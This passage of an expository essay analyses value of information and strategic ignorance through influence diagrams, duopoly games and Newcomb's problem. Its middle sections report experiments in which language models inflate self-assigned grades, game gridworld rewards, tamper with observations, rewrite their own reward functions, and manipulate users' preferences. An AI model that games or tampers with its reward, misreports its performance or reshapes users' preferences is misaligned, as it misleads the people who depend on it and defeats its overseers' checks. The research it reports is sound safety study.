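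Recent work on preference learning shows how ordinary data can break these assumptions without any tampering. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies systems that learn from users' choices between two responses to their own queries. A user's objective affects both the query and the choice, so a model may be poor at predicting what the same user would prefer for a different kind of query. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what they like and so act suboptimally. An agent whose likelihood treats their early choices as evidence of settled preferences would draw the wrong conclusions.

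*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* takes the objection further. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An agent that assumes people know their own goals has to find a reward function that explains both responses. One such function makes heroin good whenever the agent forces it on the person before asking. The agent could act on that function without breaking any rule of probability. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose comments prompted the post, replied that he had claimed only that an optimal agent would not rig its learning relative to its prior. He agreed that a bad prior or update rule can still lead to bad behaviour.

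### When the goal itself can change

So far G has been fixed, but an agent may also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100 per step. The exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further step at 100. A system that sums the ratings Bob gives at each step does best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

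A natural response, similar to the counterfactual design, is to score the system by the preferences Bob would have had if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues show that this can still reward influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would not pursue it unprompted and would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his uninfluenced preferences does best by urging him into poetry and keeping him there, even though this changes his preferences. They compare eight objectives of this general kind and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy.

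The distinction between real payoff and estimated utility is also less clear in these cases. Converting Bob is belief corruption if his original preferences define the real payoff, but not if his later ones do. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. The modeller has to decide whether the person's earlier or later judgement counts before the diagram can have a node for the real payoff.

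## Language models whose reward signal can be corrupted

The learner that did best with rocks and diamonds knew how each of its sources produced an answer. An agent without that knowledge may never be able to tell a sound reward signal from a corrupt one, however long it observes them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this for idealised agents in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), and researchers have since put language models in similar situations.

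### Corrupt-reward decision processes

The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state has a reward. A corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function $C_s$ for every state s, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns any true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. The true reward is the real payoff, and the observed reward is the estimated utility. A high observed reward can come from the true reward or from the corruption, just as a dark camera picture has two possible causes.

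The impossibility result applies when any true reward function, with values from 0 to 1, may be combined with any corruption function. Every world then has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In one world the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, and in the mirror world they are 1 and 0.2. Compared with the best it could have done, a robot that stays in the shower loses 0.8 per step in the first world, and a robot that stays in the kitchen loses 0.8 per step in the second. Tossing a coin to choose the room limits the expected loss to 0.4 per step in either world. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst policy.

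Changing the agent's goal is not enough to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that aims for true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. This agent has no reason to interfere with its sensor, but it cannot find out that the sensor is wrong. They construct problems in which at most two states are corrupt and the agent can go to any state and stay there. If 100 states are open to corruption, the agent may still lose 0.99 per step, because the state that looks best may be corrupt.

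The paper's main remedy is richer data, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no way to detect that a corrupt state's observed reward is too high. A robot that can ask somebody in the kitchen about the shower doesn't have this problem. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward if it can check each state either from a state known to be sound or from more than 2q states, since most of those must be right. With one corrupt state, for example, three reports are enough. The average loss per step of an agent that aims for true reward then approaches zero in the long run.

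Without richer data, an agent can still limit the damage through quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed reward instead of always choosing the highest. If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, the average loss in the simplest setting is at most about 0.06 per step.

### One verified record

Richer data help an agent only if it uses them. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested whether language models do. Each model read the log of a game in which a player repeatedly chose between two options, one worth 1 point and the other 0, and a numbered "source" reported the results. The first four reports were accurate. After that, the options might have swapped values, the source might have started reporting the opposite of every result, both might have happened, or neither. A swap with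 an honest source produces the same log as a lying source with no swap, so these two cases are mirror worlds like those in the 2017 proof.

Nik Khah then added a verified record, which gave the true result of one later round. The source was honest if its report matched the record and lying if it didn't. One record was enough because a source that started lying never stopped. The model had to answer "honest" or "lying" with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first. The game had 64 versions, each in four wordings.

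The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of three models from 2024. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, often failed even when the prompt stated the answer, so its other results mean little.

| Model | Honest source, no swap | Honest source, swap | Lying source, no swap | Lying source, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.4 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.7 | 41.8 | 100 | 100 |
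| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.2 | 52.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The models caught nearly every liar but often accused honest sources. Qwen2.5-72B did so 38 per cent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 per cent of the time when the options had swapped. The 38 per cent figure is more reliable. When nothing had changed, the model was always right if the prompt stated the answer, so it could evidently read the question. After a swap, it scored only 88.7 per cent on the same check, just under the 90 per cent minimum that Nik Khah had set in advance. On a strict reading of the preset rules, both of Llama's figures for honest sources also fail. The smaller gap for Qwen2.5-32B passes.

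Details unrelated to honesty also affected the verdict on honest sources. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy fell by 21 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on lying sources by more than 3.5 points. Even when the prompt stated that the source had not begun to lie and included a matching record, Llama called it a liar 29 per cent of the time.

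How much these errors matter depends on how common corrupt channels are. In the test, where half the sources lied, someone who relied on Qwen2.5-72B's verdict would have been right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If 95 per cent of sources were honest and no options swapped, trusting every source would be right 95 per cent of the time, but following the model's verdict would be right only 64 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.617 + 0.05 × 1). An agent that acted on the verdicts would then do worse than one that ignored them, even though free information can never harm an agent that chooses optimally.

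The models mostly did not act on their judgments about the source. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new options paid, with only the source's reports on them as evidence. A model that knows the source is lying should choose the option reported as losing. On the histories where they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models did this only 12 to 20 per cent of the time, and Llama 37 to 44 per cent. The verified record thus has value of information both for judging the source and for choosing an option, but the models used it mainly to judge the source. Nik Khah notes that a model allowed to reason in writing might recognise honest sources more often, so the results are weak evidence of how current reasoning models would do.

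### When the grade is the reward

Nik Khah's models gained nothing from a corrupt signal. Africa and Ting, whose proof about always-available tampering is described above, also trained models on a reward signal that the models could set themselves. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

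In the Control condition, an external score determined the reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score still determined the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20 under Control. Under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy fell to about 0.05. As in belief corruption, the estimate went up while the real result got worse. The grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. For film reviews, the excess under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, the grades for film reviews and arithmetic were about right or too low. Inflating grades did not always mean abandoning the task, since Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right under Selfgrade.

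Switching from Selfgrade to Honest is an experimental way of deleting the arrow from the grade to the reward in the causal influence diagram. Without that arrow, no directed path leads from the grade to the reward, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the grade.

Such an incentive can shape a model through training even if the model does not plan. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, which makes an output more likely when it receives an above-average reward. Under Selfgrade, high grades receive above-average rewards by definition, so they become more frequent. Under Honest, a high grade receives no more reward than a low grade for the same answer, so training does not systematically push grades up.

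But the diagrams also differ in a second arrow, Q → R, which is in the Honest diagram but not the Selfgrade diagram because the grade has replaced the external score. Nothing under Selfgrade rewards a good summary, so accuracy might have suffered even if the grade had been fixed or random. Rewarding the model with the average of its own grade and the external score would keep both arrows, and would show whether it neglects good summaries when they also increase its reward.

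An inflated grade also does not prove that there was an incentive to inflate it. The excess of 0.55 under Honest arose without any path from grade to reward, and Africa and Ting attribute it to ordinary overconfidence. An observer who saw only the grades could not tell how much of the inflation under Selfgrade had the same cause, so the evidence for an incentive comes from the difference between the conditions.

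Deleting the arrow in training may also fail to remove it elsewhere. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might realise that its grades influence whether people trust it or use it. If the model cares about those outcomes, there is still a path from its grade to them that the diagram of the training set-up leaves out.

### Judges and confidence scores

In other training schemes, the model cannot write down its own reward, but it can influence the judgement that determines it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the models' own judgements of whether an answer was right as the reward. The models made these judgements without seeing the correct answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 as the models learned to give answers that looked right, but their accuracy, measured against the correct answers,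 stayed at 0.20.

Reward and accuracy may also improve together at first and diverge later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its work. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator richer data, in the form of correct answers for 10 per cent or even 1 per cent of the problems, prevented the collapse. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pattern for models rewarded for their own certainty. In runs with models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, after early gains, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell to zero while certainty kept rising.

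Other experiments found no such collapse. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models rewarded only for confidence became more accurate as well as more confident. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model graded its own answers to health questions against a rubric, and every self-grading run beat the baseline. These runs may have succeeded because training stopped before a collapse. Other possible explanations are that the models were larger than the two whose accuracy fell to zero, and that a rubric leaves less to the grader's discretion.

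In all of these experiments, inflating the judgement can also raise the true reward as long as the judgement tracks correctness, but the graph cannot show when the judgement stops tracking it.

### Trained models and optimal ones

Incentive tests describe what an optimal agent would do, but training may produce an agent that behaves differently. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on text versions of small gridworlds, which have an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. In one gridworld, a boat earns observed reward for crossing arrows on a circular track, and the designers want it to complete laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, ending with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing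 laps would have earned about 50 on both measures, so an optimal agent maximising observed reward would have done what the designers wanted. The trained models kept stepping over the same arrow because they discovered this behaviour at once and never tried a full lap.

In another of the gridworlds, the agent can tamper with its input. It should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make all of them appear watered. Without training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel. However, the prompt did not describe the goal or the rewards, so the model might have reached the bucket for another reason, such as exploring the grid.

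Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored nearly perfectly on the hidden reward in a gridworld that tests whether agents resist being switched off. But its written reasoning showed that it had walked into the tile that switches it off because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

Language models have also tampered with the reward function itself, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, in less than 1 per cent of cases. The behaviour persisted when the models were retrained not to game the earlier tasks and when they were trained to be harmless. The review notes that ordinary training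 may never produce such a series of tasks, and leaves open whether models would tamper under natural conditions.

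## A firm that earns more by not seeing its rival's output

The first warehouse robot gains from its taped lens because a rival slows down when it sees the tape. In most of the cases since then, nobody has reacted to how well informed the agent is. A rival does so again in a market with two firms, an example simple enough to check by hand.

Each firm produces 3, 4 or 6 units. The price of a unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing, so a firm earns its own output times the price. The table shows what one firm ("the firm") earns for each output of the other ("the rival"). The rival's profits are the same with the roles swapped.

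| Firm's output | Rival produces 3 | Rival produces 4 | Rival produces 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Suppose neither firm sees the other's choice. Producing 6 earns less than producing 4 in every column, so neither firm will produce 6. Once 6 is ruled out, producing 4 earns more than producing 3 whether the rival produces 3 (20 against 18) or 4 (16 against 15). Both firms therefore produce 4 and earn 16.

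Now give the firm a window onto the rival's factory floor, and let the rival know about it. The firm will make its best reply to whatever it sees, which is 4 if the rival produces 3 or 4, and 3 if the rival produces 6. The rival can work out what each output will bring:

- producing 3 earns 3 × (12 − 7) = 15
- producing 4 earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16
- producing 6 earns 6 × (12 − 9) = 18

The rival produces 6, the firm cuts back to 3, and the firm earns 9. The window has cost it 7.

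If the firm uses a hidden camera instead, the rival still expects a blind competitor and produces 4. The firm sees this, also produces 4 and earns 16. Its accounts are accurate in all three versions, so its estimated utility equals its real payoff. Boarding up the window raises both the estimate and the payoff from 9 to 16, so it is strategic ignorance rather than belief corruption.

### Why the single-agent test misses the loss

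The value-of-information test adds the information link but keeps the rival's behaviour fixed, as it did for the first robot's camera. The rival's output is then a chance node with the value 4. The firm earns 16 with or without the link, so the test gives the window a value of zero.

The test can even give a positive value for seeing the rival's output. Suppose that one time in ten a clerical error makes the rival produce 6, whatever it intended. A firm that can't see the rival's output still does best by producing 4, and averages 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 8 = 15.2. A firm that can see it cuts back to 3 when the error happens, and averages 15.3, so the value under the test is 0.1. But a rival that knows the firm can see its output will produce 6 on purpose, leaving the firm with 9.

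The test gives the right answer for the hidden camera but fails for the window, because competitors are part of the environment and may change when somebody investigates another part of it. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as the difference from ordinary decision analysis. Ponssard (1974) had already noted in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* that any such change depends on whether the competitors become aware of the investigation.

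### Diagrams with more than one agent

A multi-agent influence diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Here $Q_f$ and $Q_r$ are the outputs of the firm and its rival, and $U_f$ and $U_r$ are their profits. Each output has an arrow to each profit, and letting the firm see its rival's output adds the information link $Q_r \to Q_f$. Each agent's best policy depends on the other's, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

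This diagram doesn't show why the rival's policy changes when the link appears. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows this with mechanised graphs, which give every node an extra parent that stands for whatever determines it. For a decision, the extra parent is the agent's decision rule, written $\Pi$, and for any other node it is the node's probability distribution. An arrow runs into a decision rule from each of these extra nodes that could affect which rule is best. Arrows between rules may form loops, although arrows between the original nodes still may not. In the duopoly, each firm's best rule depends on the other's, so arrows run both ways between $\Pi_f$ and $\Pi_r$.

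With the rules in the graph, we can distinguish changes the agents know about when they choose their rules, which Hammond and colleagues call pre-policy, from changes made after the rules are fixed, which they call post-policy. In their job-market example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. An employer's hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The employer gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

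In one equilibrium of this game, nobody goes to university and the system would reject any graduate. Suppose a law now sends everyone to university. If the hiring rule stays as it was, every worker pays for a degree and gets no job, for an average payoff of −1.5. If the employer learns of the law before choosing the rule, it knows that a degree no longer distinguishes one worker from another. Hiring everyone then earns the employer 0.5 on average, against −0.5 for hiring no one, so every worker gets a job and the workers' average payoff is 3.5.

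The hidden camera falls between these two kinds of change, since the firm knows about it and the rival does not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, by Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), extends the method to changes that only some agents can see. They put the changes in order and fix each agent's rule at the last point the agent knows about. For the hidden camera, we solve the game without the link, fix the rival's rule at "produce 4", add the link, and let the firm choose again.

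| Version | Firm sees rival's output | Rival's rule responds to firm's rule | Rival's output | Firm's output | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No window | no | yes | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Open window | yes | yes | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Hidden camera | yes | no | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The loss needs both the information link and the arrow from the firm's rule to the rival's. It reaches the firm along the path

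$$\Pi_f \to \Pi_r \to Q_r \to U_f.$$

A firm that can't see its rival's output can only choose an output, or a lottery over outputs, as its rule. A firm that can see it has a reply to each output it might observe, and the rival profits from the firm's reply to an output of 6. When the camera is hidden, the rival can't adjust to the firm's new rule, so the arrow $\Pi_f \to \Pi_r$ is missing and the firm no longer loses by observing. The ordinary value-of-information test is the special case in which only the agent knows that it has gained a source of information.

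These arrows show only that a loss is possible. Mishra and colleagues call a change "incentive invariant" if it leaves the pattern of arrows into the decision rules intact. Opening the window is incentive invariant by this definition, because each firm's best rule depends on the other's both before and after, yet the firm earns 7 less.

### The decision to board up the window

If boarding up the window is itself a decision that the rival sees, we can also represent the effect with ordinary arrows. Let W be that decision and V the view through the window, which depends on W and on the rival's output. We turn the two later choices of output into chance nodes by fixing their rules. The rival produces 4 if it sees boards and 6 if it doesn't, while the firm produces 4 when blind and otherwise makes its best reply to the view. Two of the paths from W to the firm's profit are

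$$W \to V \to Q_f \to U_f \qquad \text{and} \qquad W \to Q_r \to U_f.$$

Both the view and the rival's output pass the instrumental control test. Boarding up the window is optimal and earns the firm 16. If only the rival's output changed to what it would be with the window open, the rival would produce 6 against the firm's 4, and the firm would earn 8. If only the view changed in that way, the firm would see an output of 6 that the rival was not producing, cut its own output to 3 and earn 15.

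As with the cameras, the paths are more useful than the test. The view affects profit only through the firm's own choice of output, so that path gives the firm only an incentive for information. By Blackwell's theorem, the firm can't gain by spoiling the view while the rival's behaviour stays fixed. The gain comes through the path that runs from the boards to the rival's output and then to profit, bypassing both the view and the firm's own output decision. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, by contrast, tampering was worthwhile because the picture directly affected the reward.

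### Ignorance in place of commitment

The firm could keep its window and lose nothing if it could publicly commit to producing 4 whatever it saw. The rival would then earn 15, 16 or 12 from its three outputs, so it would choose 4. The firm would do even better by committing to produce 4 if the rival produces 3, and 6 otherwise. Under this rule the rival earns 15, 8 or 0, so it produces 3 and the firm earns 20.

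A firm that can commit to its replies therefore prefers to see its rival's output. This firm earns more without seeing it only because it can't commit, and boarding up the window is a crude substitute for commitment that stops it from reacting at all. Promising to ignore the view would not be enough, since a firm that sees its rival produce 6 earns 9 by cutting back and only 8 by keeping its promise. People may also find it hard to ignore information even when they would gain by doing so. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) found that subjects playing strictly competitive games in the laboratory could not fully ignore information when that was optimal.

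Commitment has to be visible for the same reason as blindness. Mishra and colleagues take an example in which a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are (2, 1) for T and L, (4, 0) for T and R, (1, 0) for B and L, and (3, 2) for B and R. Without commitment the leader always prefers T, the follower answers with L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. Tossing a coin between T and B, also in public, earns the leader 3.5. But if the follower doesn't know about a commitment to B, she still plays L, and the leader gets 1. (The paper's text has 2 for this case, but its own payoffs give 1.)

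### Several equilibria

The loss of 7 depends on the assumption that the rival expects the firm to make its best reply to any output, including outputs the rival never chooses. Nash equilibrium requires the firm to make its best reply only to the output the rival actually chooses, so it also allows other outcomes.

Suppose the window is open and the firm's policy is to produce 4 whatever it sees. The rival then does best by producing 4, and the firm has no reason to change its policy because the rival never produces 6. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the firm earns 16. The rule of flooding the market unless the rival produces 3 is also part of a Nash equilibrium, in which the firm earns 20. So if the firms don't randomise, opening the window may change the firm's profit by −7, 0 or +4, depending on which Nash equilibrium they play.

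*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the existence of multiple equilibria as the first obstacle to defining a single value of information. For a single agent, the analyst can compare the highest expected utility with more and with less noise in the signal. In a game, the analyst must first choose which equilibria to compare. Hammond and colleagues instead report the set of answers across all the equilibria that fit the assumptions about how agents decide. One can then ask what holds in every equilibrium.

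Subgame perfection, a stricter assumption, shortens the list to the one outcome in which the firm earns 9. It requires the firm to have a best reply to every output the rival might produce, including those it never does, and so excludes threats that the firm would not carry out. The firm then doesn't need to forecast the rival's rule, so the arrow $\Pi_r \to \Pi_f$ disappears from the mechanised graph, while $\Pi_f \to \Pi_r$ remains. The clerical error from earlier leads to the same outcome without the stricter assumption. If the rival sometimes produces 6 by mistake, the firm needs a good reply to 6, and the rival can count on that reply.

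### When information hurts and when it cannot

Information about the world can also hurt firms, even when neither observes the other. Suppose two firms must each open a shop in one of two towns, and a factory is equally likely to come to either town. A shop earns 10 if it is alone in the factory town, 3 if it shares that town, and nothing in the other town. If neither firm knows where the factory will be, they can settle in different towns and earn 5 each on average. Neither would gain by joining the other, because it would then average only 1.5. If both learn the factory's location before choosing, both go there and earn 3 each.

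Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study such cases by introducing a "maven", an outsider who has relevant information but does not play the game. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the only Nash equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. If the maven announces the factory's location to both firms, the only Nash equilibrium is the outcome in which each earns 3. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, cite the 1990 paper for the general point that common knowledge can leave every player worse off when interests conflict.

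Information can harm everyone without giving any one of them a reason to stay ignorant. Once one shop knows where the factory will be, the other earns 3 if it also finds out and averages 1.5 if it doesn't. Each shop would like the news suppressed, but neither gains by staying ignorant itself. The duopoly is different because the firm gains by not seeing its rival's output.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who gets it. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* lists this among the properties that characterise the value of such games. It holds because each player's equilibrium payoff is the most that player can guarantee against a hostile opponent, and more information adds policies without removing any, so the guarantee can't fall. In the duopoly, the firm can guarantee itself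 9 by producing 3, with or without the window. It earns 16 when blind, so the window can reduce its earnings by up to 7 without taking them below this guarantee.

The graph alone doesn't determine whether a firm earns more by not seeing its rival's output. If each firm in the same market instead receives its own profit minus its rival's, the graph keeps the same arrows but the game becomes zero-sum. Producing 6 is then the best reply to any output, so both firms produce 6 and each receives 0, whether or not one can see the other's output.

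Extra information is also harmless, in a weaker sense, in games where a single combination of payoffs is best for every player. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove that some equilibrium of such a game achieves that combination, and that no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. When no such combination exists, they show that there is always a game with the same range of payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information. The duopoly has no such combination, because the firm's best outcome gives it 20 and the rival 15, and the rival's best outcome reverses those payoffs.

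Despite this guarantee, players who know more might still coordinate on a worse equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues point out that the theorem covers games in which everyone acts once, at the same time, without seeing what the others do, so it doesn't strictly apply to a firm that can see its rival's output.

*The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2003) studies two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, with costs proportional to output. It derives conditions under which public information is worth having and others under which it is harmful.

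### Being blind and being thought blind

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to how the loss was calculated, because the figures of 16 and 9 come from equilibria of two different games, one with a window and one without. He argues for embedding both situations in a single larger game and proves that a player who alone becomes better informed within that game can't be worse off in equilibrium.

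We can build such a game by giving the firm a hidden camera with probability p. The rival knows p but can't tell whether the camera is there, so it must choose one output for both cases. If a firm without the camera would produce 4, the rival earns 16 by producing 4, and an expected 18p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 6p by producing 6. The rival therefore produces 4 when p is below two thirds, and the firm earns 16 with or without the camera.

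At p = 0.9 the rival produces 6. A firm without a camera knows this and produces 3, so it earns 9, the same as it would with a camera. Within this game the camera never hurts the firm, as Neyman's theorem requires. The firm loses 7 because the rival believes it is probably being watched, and an honest firm without a camera loses the same amount. For values of p between one half and two thirds, both patterns are equilibria, so even the rival's exact degree of suspicion doesn't determine the outcome.

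Neyman's result is therefore compatible with the firm earning less when it has a window. Seeing the rival's output doesn't lower the firm's expected profit when the rival's beliefs stay fixed. A firm boards up its window to change those beliefs, which works only if the rival is convinced that the firm can no longer see.

Convincing the rival that the firm is blind may be difficult. Suppose the clerical error is back and the firm could install a free camera behind the boards that nobody would ever find. If the rival intended to produce 4, the firm would gain 0.1 by installing the camera, so it would. The rival would foresee this and produce 6, and the firm would earn 9 in every equilibrium, with or without the boards. An inspection scheme that made a hidden camera cost more than 0.1 on average would restore an equilibrium in which the firm stays blind and earns 15.2 on average. The warehouse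 robot's tape has the same weakness, since it works only while the rival's operators believe there is no second lens behind it.

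## A predictor that foresees how the agent will respond to what it sees

The rival in the duopoly profits from the firm's window because it can work out how the firm will respond to what the firm sees. A predictor has the same role in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. The predictor makes its prediction and acts on it before the agent decides anything, including whether to look.

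### One box or two

An agent faces two boxes. The small box contains $1,000, and the large, closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor has already forecast this choice and put the million in the large box only if it expected the agent to leave the small one. Suppose at first that the predictor never errs.

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best causal effects. Its choice can't change what is already in the large box, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever the large box contains. The agent therefore takes both, as the predictor expected, and earns 1,000. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would give it reason to expect the best outcome. Leaving the small box is conclusive evidence that the large one is full, so this agent takes only the large box and earns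 1,000,000.

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing that the large one is full. A policy must now specify what the agent does if the large box is full and what it does if the large box is empty, so there are four deterministic policies.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Large box | Payoff |
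|---|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | take both | full | 1,000,000 |
| leave the small box | leave the small box | full | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take both | empty | 1,000 |
| take both | leave the small box | empty | 0 |

The last policy is why the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a full box rather than its actual choice. An agent with this policy takes both boxes if the large one is full and takes only the large one if it is empty. As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, any forecast of this agent's actual choice would be wrong.

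The causal agent still takes both boxes. So does the evidential agent, because once it can see into the large box, leaving the small one no longer gives it evidence about the contents. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so each agent earns 1,000 dollars. A third kind of agent chooses its whole policy in advance and carries it out. It earns 1,000,000 dollars, although it has to leave behind 1,000 dollars that it can see. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a theory of this kind.

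The next table gives each agent's average payoff with the perfect predictor and with one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Agent | Perfect predictor, box hidden | Perfect predictor, box visible | 99 per cent accurate, box hidden | 99 per cent accurate, box visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Evidential | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Chooses its policy in advance | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 990,010 |

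With the perfect predictor, seeing the box doesn't change the payoff of the causal agent or of the agent that chooses its policy in advance, but it costs the evidential agent 999,000 dollars. The evidential agent would pay any smaller sum not to look, provided the predictor also foresaw this choice. With the fallible predictor, the agent that chooses in advance gains 10 dollars on average by seeing the box, because it takes the small box in the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the large one empty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise finds that functional agents do better in the transparent version than in the original.

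An evidential agent's expected loss from looking depends on what it counts as evidence. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) let the agent choose whether to look into the large box, with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and even prior odds that the box is full. One evidential agent counts only its next action as evidence. Its decision to look is no evidence about the contents, so it expects 501,000 from looking and then taking both boxes. Another counts its whole policy as evidence and expects 11,000 from the same plan. Both expect 990,000 from taking only the large box without looking, so the first would pay up to 489,000 to avoid looking and the second up to 979,000. The second agent also expects 990,000 from looking and then taking only the large box, but it knows it wouldn't follow that plan, because on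 seeing a full box it would take both boxes to get 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000.

### An arrow from the decision rule to the prediction

In the diagram, P is the prediction, which settles the contents of the large box, D is the decision and U is the payoff. Both P and D have arrows into U, and in the transparent version an information link also runs from P to D. An arrow from D to P can't explain the predictor's accuracy, because the choice comes too late to affect the prediction. In the transparent version, that arrow would also form a loop with the information link.

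MacDermott and colleagues solve this with a mechanised graph, which has extra nodes for the rules behind the variables. They draw an arrow from the agent's decision rule, Π, to the mechanism that produces the prediction, $\tilde P$. The rule then affects the payoff along two paths:

$$\Pi \to \tilde P \to P \to U \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pi \to D \to U.$$

The three agents differ in the quantity they maximise on this graph. Here o stands for whatever the agent has observed.

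- Causal: $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D = d),\, o]$
- Evidential: $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d,\, o]$
- Choosing a policy in advance: $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\Pi = \pi)]$

The causal agent intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from Π to D, so its choice carries no information about the prediction. The evidential agent leaves that arrow in place. Its choice is evidence about its rule, and its rule is evidence about the prediction, so the path $D \leftarrow \Pi \to \tilde P \to P \to U$ is active while the box is closed. If the agent sees the contents, it observes P, which blocks the path. The third agent intervenes on the rule itself and doesn't condition on what it sees, so both paths from Π remain open.

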